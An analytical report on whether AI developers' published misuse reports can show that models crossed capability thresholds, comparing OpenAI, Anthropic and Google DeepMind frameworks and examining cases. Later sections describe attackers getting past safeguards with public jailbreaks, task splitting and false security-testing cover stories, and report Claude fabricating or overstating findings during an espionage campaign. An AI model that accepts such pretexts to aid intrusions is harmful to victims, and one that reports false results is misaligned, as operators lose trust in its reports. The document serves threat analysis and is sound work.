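# AI developers' misuse reports as evidence about capability thresholds

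## What the misuse reports are and what a capability threshold is

Misuse reports are AI developers' public accounts of malicious users they have detected and banned. A recent one from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from a network of fake dating apps to a suspected Russian espionage group that automated much of its hacking.

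Anthropic and its main competitors have also published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are required. Whether the misuse reports can show that a model has crossed a threshold depends first on whether the harm in a given case has one, and often it does not.

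### The reports since 2024

The series began in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published coordinated accounts of state-linked hackers who had used OpenAI's models. A year later, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called the company the first AI research lab to publish such reports. They said the reports were meant to support efforts by the United States, allied governments and industry partners to prevent abuse. OpenAI has continued the series, publishing another report titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* in February 2026.

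Google's reports date from January and November 2025 and from February, May, September and November 2026. The latest, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), has the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". "Agentic" refers to agent frameworks, software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The subtitle describes a threshold in attackers' activity, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a particular model can do. The report also covers non-Google tools alongside Gemini, Google's own model, so not all of it can come from Google's user records.

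Anthropic published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025, and a long one in September 2026. In the 2026 report, it says that the cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. It hopes the report will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms and help governments and civil society see more clearly how threats take shape. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents these reports as measurements of how capable a model is.

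### How a developer makes a report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the team behind its reports, lists six steps in the team's work. The team detects concerning activity through automated tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and how. They attribute the activity to someone "where the evidence allows". Anthropic disrupts the activity by banning the accounts. It then uses the findings to strengthen its policies, product safeguards and classifiers, the automated filters that flag or block dangerous requests and answers. "When relevant", it shares what it learned with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public.

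Two of the six steps, attribution and sharing, are conditional, so a case can end in a ban and an improved classifier without the public hearing of it.

The reports are valuable because they draw on records that only the developer has. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can read users' prompts and the model's outputs, along with account data such as sign-up, payment and connection details. A security firm that investigates a break-in from the victim's side finds malware and network traffic, and usually has to guess whether a model helped to produce them. The developer's report gives the firm a narrative, sometimes with indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as domain names, that defenders can look for in their own systems). These traces can confirm that an attack took place, but not how much of the work the model did.

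Developers also see only part of what users do with a model's output. If a user copies a script out of a chat window and runs it elsewhere, the developer sees the script but not the result. For instance, Anthropic reports that extortionists inside an energy company's systems claimed they could control the charging current of customers' home car chargers, but it does not confirm the claim. Developers see more when a model runs in an agent framework, because the results of each command return to the model as input and so enter the record. Anthropic writes that AI carried out or orchestrated the work directly in most of the operations in its September 2026 report, so its recent cases should rest on fuller records than earlier cases involving question-and-answer chat.

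OpenAI notes that threat actors combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that they may use different companies' models at different points in the same operation. When they do, each developer has evidence of only the part that involved its own models, and no single company can close that gap.

### Thresholds and uplift

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes capability thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as points at which specific abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". It counted twelve developers with published safety policies, including the three whose misuse reports matter most to this report.

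OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each area the company tracks. A shorter companion text, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes High as ability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical as ability that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI is unusual in putting numbers on "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

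Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has separate thresholds for non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 for short, though these labels don't appear in the policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The company sets each one by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum ability a model would need to follow them. Since April 2026, it has also had a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for significant but not severe harm.

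Several of these definitions depend on uplift, which is $Y_1 - Y_0$, where $Y_1$ is what an actor achieves with the model and $Y_0$ is what the same actor would have achieved without it. A developer's records provide evidence about $Y_1$. Nobody observes $Y_0$, because the actor did have the model, so it has to be estimated or inferred from a comparison with other people.

The table lists the main misuse thresholds, closely paraphrased, with the comparison each developer specifies. A zero-day exploit, mentioned under OpenAI's Critical level, is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

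| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with a basic relevant technical background, enabling them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the top US risk class; or, connected to equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat with no human intervention | Not stated |
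| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and build zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention; or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | Not stated |
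| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |
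| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in reference scenarios to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on the same scale | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, with additional severe harm as a reasonable result | No generative AI |

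The comparison in the right-hand column affects whether a case counts as uplift. If Claude gave a user laboratory advice that any rival chatbot would also have given, the advice is uplift compared with the tools of 2021, but not compared with the other models available that day. The thresholds that state a comparison all use a baseline of weaker AI or no AI, so the availability of a rival does not by itself keep a model below them. It can matter later, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both consider what other developers' models can already do when they decide how strong their safeguards must be.

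OpenAI's cyber thresholds work differently. They describe a performance, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target, and a model either manages it or does not. For a reader of case reports this is a friendlier kind of threshold, as it needs no estimate of what the attacker would have done alone. ("Reasonably hardened" still leaves plenty to argue about.)

The word "uplift" also appears in the misuse reports, in a looser sense. Anthropic defines it there as either the boost that AI gives to an actor's capability or the extra harm that the actor did because of AI, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. This definition combines two quantities that can differ. If an attacker's abilities double but the attack fails, the capability boost is large and there is no extra harm. An already competent attacker who finds a badly defended database may do enormous harm with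 little help. Thresholds concern ability, so the boost is the relevant quantity, but a case report can usually document the damage best.

### What crossing a threshold means

A capability threshold describes what a model could do, so a model can reach it before anyone has used the model that way. OpenAI notes in a footnote that past deployment is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened.

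It is also a claim about the model without its safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by the risk that a model would pose "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and gives it the best agent software available, to approximate the most a determined attacker could get from it. The people in the misuse reports used the ordinary product, with its safeguards in place except where they got round them.

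A claim that a capability threshold has been crossed is also a claim about a particular model. The misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report took place on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of it involved the Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission). The Haiku, Sonnet and Opus cases are therefore at best indirect evidence about Mythos.

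The companies set different requirements for models that cross a threshold. OpenAI requires a model at High to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and a model at Critical to have them while it is still being developed. Google DeepMind's governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external release, and any model at a critical level needs a written safety case. Anthropic has softened its commitment. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" ("AI Safety Level 3") protections, which include classifiers, access controls and measures against theft of the model.

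Developers were revising the policies that define their thresholds while the reported cases were happening. Five new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026, within the period that its September report covers, and the 26 May version revised the threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, but Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds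 on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* applied the Critical cyber level to a new model. A claim that a case "shows a threshold crossed" is therefore incomplete without the model, the developer and the version of the policy.

### Which reported harms have a threshold

Anthropic sorts the cases in its September 2026 report into seven harm areas. The next table sets them against the three frameworks.

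| Harm area in the report | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | None | High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| Influence operations | None | None; left out of the framework since April 2025 | Harmful manipulation level 1, exploratory |
| Surveillance | None | None | None |
| Scams and fraud | None | None | None of its own; manipulation level in extreme cases |
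| Biological misuse | Non-novel and novel weapons | High and Critical | CBRN uplift level 1 and a lower tracked level |
| Conventional weapons | None of its own; an example under automated research | None | None |
| Distillation | None | None | None |

Only biological misuse has a threshold in all three columns. Surveillance, scams, conventional weapons and distillation have no dedicated threshold in any of them. Evidence of more, and worse, surveillance systems built with Claude would therefore not count as a step towards a threshold in any developer's framework.

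OpenAI has deliberately set no capability threshold for influence operations. It tracks a capability only if the path to harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021, at least on that scale or at that cost), and either instantaneous or irremediable. When it revised its framework in 2025, OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and assigned it to its usage rules and its continuing investigations of misuse, which include disrupting influence operations. Its misuse reports on these operations are therefore part of what it does instead of setting a threshold. Google DeepMind kept a manipulation level, but called the research behind it nascent and said the level might change substantially.

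Fraud would probably fail OpenAI's test on severity, because losses would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than any ring of fake dating apps causes. Scams at a new scale or price might well count as net new.

The top-left cell is empty because Anthropic, surprisingly, has no formal cyber threshold. The table in its policy has four rows, for non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. The policy covers computer security mainly to protect Anthropic's own models from theft. Yet Anthropic opens its September 2026 report with cyber operations and makes some of its strongest claims there, such as that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases in that section cannot show that Claude has crossed an Anthropic cyber threshold, because none exists. Comparing them with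 the wording of OpenAI's threshold is informative, but OpenAI's promises do not bind Anthropic. Anthropic mentions that Mythos has protections that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, but it has not published a level of ability at which such protections are required.

The closest threshold to conventional weapons in Anthropic's policy is the one for automated research, which lists "weapons development" as one of several examples. A system meets it by fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams, so helping one person with one weapon would not meet it. For now, Anthropic evaluates this capability only for research on AI itself.

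Some thresholds have no natural counterpart in a misuse report because they cover risks that don't require a malicious customer. OpenAI's third tracked area is AI self-improvement, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have thresholds for automated AI research and for models that might undermine human control. The misuse reports and thresholds overlap on biological and chemical weapons at all three companies, on cyberattacks at two, and tentatively on manipulation at one.

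Even there, observed misuse has a supporting role in the frameworks. Anthropic's policy includes threat intelligence among its protections, as a way to keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Google DeepMind lists the historical incidence of misuse among the factors in judging whether safeguards are strong enough, and it may also consult monitoring after release when it assesses capability. But it describes its own pre-planned tests as "the most direct evidence for whether these thresholds have been reached". OpenAI also starts from such tests, then applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which can include a misuse case but doesn't assign it any particular weight.

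## What a report can show about a threshold, and what silence can show

How much weight a misuse case deserves in such a judgment depends on how much of the path from case to threshold the developer can document. A case shows that a model has crossed a threshold only if five things are true:

1. The actor used this model.
2. The model did the work that the developer credits to it.
3. The work succeeded.
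4. The actor could not have done it without the model.
5. The result reaches the severity that the threshold names.

These five claims are separate, and an investigator can be right about four of them and wrong about the other. A hypothetical investigator who is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, would be only 59% sure of all five. Some thresholds require less. OpenAI's cyber levels describe what a model can do, so a case could meet them even if the attacker didn't need the model.

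### What a developer's records can establish

A developer's records show most clearly whether an actor used the model. Tying the account to a known group takes more evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI described a cluster of Chinese-language accounts with a firm tie, since at least one used an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. For a cluster of Korean-language accounts, OpenAI had only overlaps in language, time zone and theme with attacks described by the security firm Trellix, and it said it could not make an attribution on its own. Identity matters most for thresholds about novices, because a case counts only if the user was a novice.

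The model's share of the work is harder to establish once a user takes its output elsewhere. After ChatGPT refused direct requests from one Russian-speaking malware developer, the developer asked for pieces instead, such as code to read saved browser passwords. OpenAI says the developer "likely assembled" them elsewhere. In the Korean-language case, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs that Trellix described.

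Google has an advantage here because it tracks hacking groups both inside and outside its own chatbot. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group it calls UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards had targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign. The link was weaker for Temp.HEX, a group based in China, which used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people, including some in Pakistan. Its campaign later included similar targets in Pakistan, but Google saw no direct targeting that resulted from the research. Propagandists also asked Gemini for articles and other material, but Google found none of it in circulation.

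The actor's own word is usually the only evidence that the work succeeded. In the case of the Russian-speaking developer, OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently verify any off-platform activity". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI warned that it could not confirm this, yet it introduced the same case as an operation "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", which sounds much firmer than the evidence. Staff in the scam centre also had a reason to exaggerate, because they were writing performance reports for supervisors.

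Logs don't record what would have happened without the model, but one case in the same OpenAI report comes unusually close. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead anyway. This is partial evidence about $Y_0$, what the actor achieves without the model. The user also described locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones, so the operation may still have used AI, whereas Google DeepMind's thresholds require a comparison with no AI. The operation might also have gone better with a plan from ChatGPT.

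Severity differs from the other parts of a threshold because nobody would need a developer's logs to learn of a misuse case that killed thousands of people. But a threshold concerns what a model could do, so an analyst does not have to wait for deaths to occur. The analyst has to judge what the same help would achieve for a more ruthless user or against a bigger target, and the logs are only a starting point. Successfully disrupting an attack makes this judgment harder, because nobody learns how much damage the attack would have done. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes an attacker who had a zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thought that its own discovery of the exploit might have prevented this.

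### One large case against many small ones

A model has a dangerous ability if there is at least one way of getting it to do the dangerous thing, so a single case in which all five claims hold is enough to prove the ability exists. But no number of minor cases can prove that the model lacks it. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes Iranian state hackers asking Gemini for translations, help with error messages and a list of critical software flaws from 2023. These requests are evidence of what the hackers wanted at the time, but they would look the same whether or not Gemini could have run an attack on a power grid.

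Failed attempts are more interesting, but most of the published failures are refusals. In one of Google's examples, a state-backed group pasted a publicly available jailbreak into Gemini and asked for a small program to convert text. Gemini wrote it in one programming language but refused to write it in another. The group tried a second public jailbreak to get code for flooding a website with traffic, met another refusal and gave up. These failures are evidence that the safeguards worked against attackers who made fairly little effort, but a threshold concerns what the model can do without safeguards. Google wrote that Gemini's safety measures "restricted content that would enhance adversary capabilities", which, taken literally, means that the unrestricted model could have helped the attackers.

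TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* mentions a Chinese state group that tried and failed to use Gemini to reverse-engineer a Carbon Black security product. If Gemini refused, the failure is no evidence about whether it could do the task. If Gemini tried and got it wrong, that is some evidence that it couldn't. The evidence would be strong only if the hackers were skilled and persistent and had an unrestricted model. A laboratory test can arrange those conditions, but the cases in ban reports almost never meet them.

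A report of misuse is also limited as evidence. A break-in by experienced spies who used a model shows something about what the model can do for experienced spies, but not that a novice could have done the same. The lower biological thresholds are about novices.

### A worked example

The difference between a case and silence can be put in numbers. All of the numbers here are invented.

Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.30 that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, there is a 0.8 chance that someone gets the model to carry out misuse serious enough to qualify. The developer has a 0.5 chance of detecting such misuse, since some users escape notice, and a 0.5 chance of publishing what it detects, since it chooses which cases to describe. The chance that the developer publishes a qualifying case is then $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.20$. If the model has not crossed the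 threshold, there is still a 0.02 chance that the developer publishes a case that seems to qualify, because investigators sometimes get one of the five claims wrong.

Bayes' rule gives the probability after a published case:

$$P(\text{crossed} \mid \text{case}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.060}{0.074} \approx 0.81$$

If no such case appears:

$$P(\text{crossed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.240}{0.926} \approx 0.26$$

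The case raises the analyst's probability from 0.30 to 0.81, while silence lowers it only to 0.26. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the case, the ratio is $0.20 / 0.02 = 10$. For silence it is $0.80 / 0.98 \approx 0.82$, which is close to 1, the value that would mean no information, because silence is likely whether or not the model is dangerous.

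Silence becomes more informative as detection improves, though more slowly than one might hope. The table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Chance of detection | Chance of publication | Chance of a published case if crossed | Probability of crossing after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

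Even a developer that catches everyone lowers the figure only to 0.21 if it publishes half of its cases. If it publishes them all, the figure falls to 0.08. The figure stays above zero mainly because, even if the model has crossed the threshold, there is a one-in-five chance that nobody has yet used it that way.

The 0.81 depends heavily on the 0.02 probability that developers publish mistaken or overstated cases. If that figure were 0.10, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the same dramatic report would raise the probability to only 0.46, rather than 0.81. In an alarming case, the claims that most need scrutiny are therefore those that the developer's records cannot establish, usually whether the work succeeded and what the actor could have done without the model.

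Good safeguards make the public safer, but they also make silence less informative about what a model can do. If they stop nine out of ten of the serious attempts in the example, the chance of a published qualifying case falls to 0.02. That is the same as the chance of a mistaken one, so silence leaves the analyst's estimate unchanged at 0.30.

Several silent reports together are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent. Four independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.82, would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.16. But an actor who knows how to avoid notice in one quarter probably still knows in the next, so the reports are not independent. They also cover a succession of models, and silence about a 2024 model is no evidence about the ability of its 2026 successor.

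### The statements that found nothing new

Developers have also said explicitly that they looked and found no new capability. These statements began in February 2024 with coordinated accounts, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Google made a similar statement in January 2025, followed by OpenAI in October 2025 and Google again in February 2026.

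| Date and developer | Finding | What the developer searched |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, Microsoft | No "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques" | Use of OpenAI's models, starting from the infrastructure of hacking groups that Microsoft already knew |
| February 2024, OpenAI | "Only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks | Accounts of five state-linked groups, found with Microsoft's help; the finding itself comes from earlier tests of GPT-4 |
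| January 2025, Google | "Not yet developing novel capabilities" | Prompts typed into the Gemini web application by state hackers and propagandists that Google already tracked |
| October 2025, OpenAI | No "novel offensive capabilities" | The cyber operations that OpenAI had disrupted and was describing |
| February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group | No "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape" | State hackers and propagandists, mainly in the last quarter of 2025 |

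OpenAI's 2024 statement comes closest to a claim about a threshold, but it is not based on the misuse cases. Under the headline, OpenAI wrote that "our findings" showed the limited capabilities. Further down, it attributed the result to earlier red-team assessments (trials in which experts play the attacker) that it had run with outside specialists, and said only that the five groups' activities were consistent with that result. Those activities would also have been consistent with a much more capable GPT-4, because the groups mostly wanted translations, public information and help with simple scripts.

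Microsoft and Google both began with threat actors they already knew. At the time, Microsoft was tracking more than 300, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs, and it called the five it profiled a sample. This is a sensible way to find professional hackers, but it would almost certainly miss a biology student with no criminal record, who is closer to the person the lower biological thresholds describe. None of the statements concerns biological or chemical weapons, the only kind of malicious use for which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold.

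The searches also had limits that the headline findings do not mention. Google's January 2025 analysis covered groups from more than 20 countries, but only their use of the web application, not software that calls Gemini directly. In September 2025 Google found malware that called Gemini this way, which it named HONESTCUE. The malware sent Gemini a fixed request for code and ran what came back. Google also noted in January 2025 that Russian state hackers had made only limited use of Gemini. They may have had little interest in AI or preferred another company's model, and Google cannot determine which from Gemini's records.

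Google's February 2026 denial resembles its January 2025 denial but rules out less, because the bar for what it denied was higher. In between, the company had reported something new. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that attackers were moving beyond productivity gains and experimenting with novel AI-enabled malware in active operations. Her main example was PROMPTSTEAL, with which the Russian state group APT28 had a language model generate commands for stealing documents while the malware was running. In its full report of the same day, Google (2025) called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Google's February 2026 report described experiments with "novel capabilities in malware families" but denied any breakthrough. The two claims are consistent, since a capability can be novel without being a breakthrough.

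Most of these statements also include the word "yet", and they go out of date quickly. The exploit that Google believed someone had built with AI came to light three months after the February 2026 report. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models, drawing on its Mandiant unit's investigations of break-ins as well as on Gemini data. The February statement may have been accurate when Google made it, but it was not a forecast.

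### Nothing new in kind, and no uplift

A finding of "no novel capabilities" does not rule out uplift. It means that attackers did no type of thing they could not do before, but uplift also includes achieving more of what they could already do.

The developers reported gains of the second kind. Google wrote in January 2025 that generative AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume". For skilled users, it compared generative AI to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that package known hacking techniques for reuse. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that the Chinese-language operators were looking for "incremental efficiency in existing workflows". Neither company gave a figure for the gain, so readers cannot tell whether it was a saving of ten minutes or a tenfold increase in attacks.

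The size matters because scale alone can produce severe harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group attacks 10 companies a month by hand and gets into 5% of them, or one every two months. If a model lets it attack 400 companies a month with the same techniques and success rate, it gets into 20 a month. An investigator who looked only for new techniques would report no change.

Speed can matter even more, because attackers are often in a race with defenders. When a software maker releases a security update, an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw that the update repairs. If companies take a week to install the update and the attacker needs ten days to build an exploit by hand, the exploit comes too late. But if an AI agent builds it in one day, using a method that every specialist already knew, the attacker has six days to use it.

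Google later described something close to this. John Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were going after known flaws "with much greater speed and scale" and mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods. According to the same article, Google had found agents that compare code before and after an update, build an exploit and test it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a campaign Google found in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, an old type of crime, in under six hours.

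The lower thresholds mostly do not require novelty. OpenAI's High levels cover *known* biological threats and the scaling-up of cyberattacks, and Anthropic's CB-1 covers non-novel weapons. Novelty becomes a criterion at higher levels, in CB-2 and parts of OpenAI's Critical levels. A finding of "no novel capabilities" is therefore evidence mostly about the higher thresholds, and a model could cross a lower one even if that finding is correct.

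### Three ways to read the record

Some readers take the reports as reassurance. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote when the January 2025 report came out that "the defenders are still ahead -- for now". There is a decent argument for this view. State hackers are skilled and well motivated, and Google could read what the groups it tracked typed into Gemini, yet those groups used it for routine tasks. For them, the chance of detection may have been well above the 0.5 in the example. Sergey Shykevich of the security firm Check Point told TechTarget that his company was not seeing sophisticated or previously unseen malware made with AI either. But the argument depends on a competent intelligence service being willing to do its most sensitive work in an American company's chatbot, from accounts the company could trace to it. If it would not, Google would see only routine tasks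 in any case. Even if it would, the argument applies only to the models of 2024.

Others take the reports as a warning. A post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with OpenAI's first report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, called the 2024 cases "very tangible evidence" of risks that people in AI safety had long predicted, such as help with targeted phishing. Microsoft similarly said it published to expose "early-stage, incremental moves" before they became significant attacks. The reports partly support this reading, since they progress from scripts and translations in 2024 to malware that queries a model in 2025 and agents that run whole campaigns in 2026. Developers catch only some misuse, so actual misuse at each date was probably at least as advanced as the reports showed. But the progression could also reflect more users, better detection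 or a greater willingness to publish. And phishing emails are not evidence of any ability named in the cyber or biological thresholds.

The third view is that the reports show little either way, and it is the best supported view for silence and minor cases. In the TechTarget article, Alex Delamotte, a researcher at SentinelLabs, agreed with Google's findings but pointed out that attackers readily get useful code from these models without asking for anything overtly malicious. One of Google's examples was code to read a Windows computer's event logs, which any system administrator might want. OpenAI says that such "gray zone" requests make up a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees. When an attacker collects harmless-looking parts from a chatbot and assembles them elsewhere, the developer cannot tell what the finished tool did, so its report is weak evidence about ability either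 way. The view is much less convincing for operations that attackers run through an agent framework, because the commands and their results stay in the developer's records.

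## Case reports of AI-assisted cyber operations

Cases in which a model itself ran commands on victims' systems deserve the closest reading. Anthropic has described several since August 2025, and gives each attacker a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The latest accounts include more information that outsiders can check than the earlier ones did, but none measures what the attackers could have done without Claude.

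### The data-extortion operation of August 2025

GTG-2002 was a criminal, apparently working alone, who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that runs in a computer's command line and can write programs and run commands there.

Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, helped the criminal move through networks during live break-ins, collected login details, and disguised malicious programs so antivirus software would miss them. It then sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes tailored to each victim.

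It is harder to tell how much the criminal contributed. They had given Claude a standing file of instructions, with their preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic called the file "simply a preferential guide" and wrote that Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions. But someone who can write down their preferred ways of breaking into a network already has some knowledge of hacking, so the case is weak evidence about what Claude can do for a novice.

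Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. It is unclear how many of the 17 lost data. Anthropic gave the highest ransom demand as $500,000 in one place but wrote elsewhere that demands occasionally exceeded that amount, and it did not say whether anyone paid.

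Anthropic labels all the exhibits "simulated", including an instruction file, an analysis written after a break-in and a ransom note, so readers can't use them as primary evidence to check its claims. Anthropic had good reasons not to print a working criminal's instructions or a victim's details, and it shared technical indicators with partners.

The claims about uplift in this case also vary in strength. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand, which is easy to believe. A few pages later, it wrote that a single operator can now achieve the impact of an entire criminal team. Supporting that much larger claim would require some record of what criminal teams usually achieve.

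### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Beijing denied any involvement, according to The Express Tribune. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the full account, and Anthropic published a shorter version for general readers the same day.

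The group had built an agent framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks for many copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them. It then stopped until a person approved the attack. Once approved, it collected passwords, tried them on other systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value.

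These are the main figures from the full report and from Anthropic's summary post of the same title (2025).

| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | About 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful" |
| Claude's share of the work | 80–90% |
| Human decision points | Perhaps 4–6 per hacking campaign |
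| Finding and exploiting a flaw (example) | Claude 1–4 hours, a person 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting a database (example) | Claude 2–6 hours, a person 5–20 minutes |
| False results from Claude | "Frequently" overstated findings, "occasionally" fabricated data; no count |

Claude's false results included login details that didn't work and "discoveries" that were public information. The operators had to spend time checking all of its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

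The 80–90% figure drew the most attention but is hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote that the figure came from an analysis of operational tempo, request volumes and activity patterns, but it did not publish the calculation or define a unit of work. In the two worked examples, humans account for about 1% to 14% of the time, mostly below the 10–20% human share that Anthropic estimated overall, so Anthropic presumably counted something other than hours.

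Accounts also differ on what Claude did 80–90% of. The full report applies the figure to "tactical work", and the summary post applies it to the campaign. In spoken testimony to Congress in December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, applied it to the work that "previously required humans to do" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). These are different quantities. For example, people built the agent framework, and their programming is part of the campaign but not part of the tactical work.

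An AI model can also do a large share of the work in an attack without providing much uplift, because existing tools may already automate that work. Password crackers, for example, did nearly all of the guessing in password attacks long before hackers had language models.

Graham gave a more useful estimate, which he called preliminary, that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. But this may be the 80–90% figure restated. If a model does 90% of the work, one person using it does the work of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ people without it. If it does 80%, one person does the work of five. This calculation assumes that people would otherwise have done by hand everything Claude did, but a real team would have used scripts and scanners for some of it.

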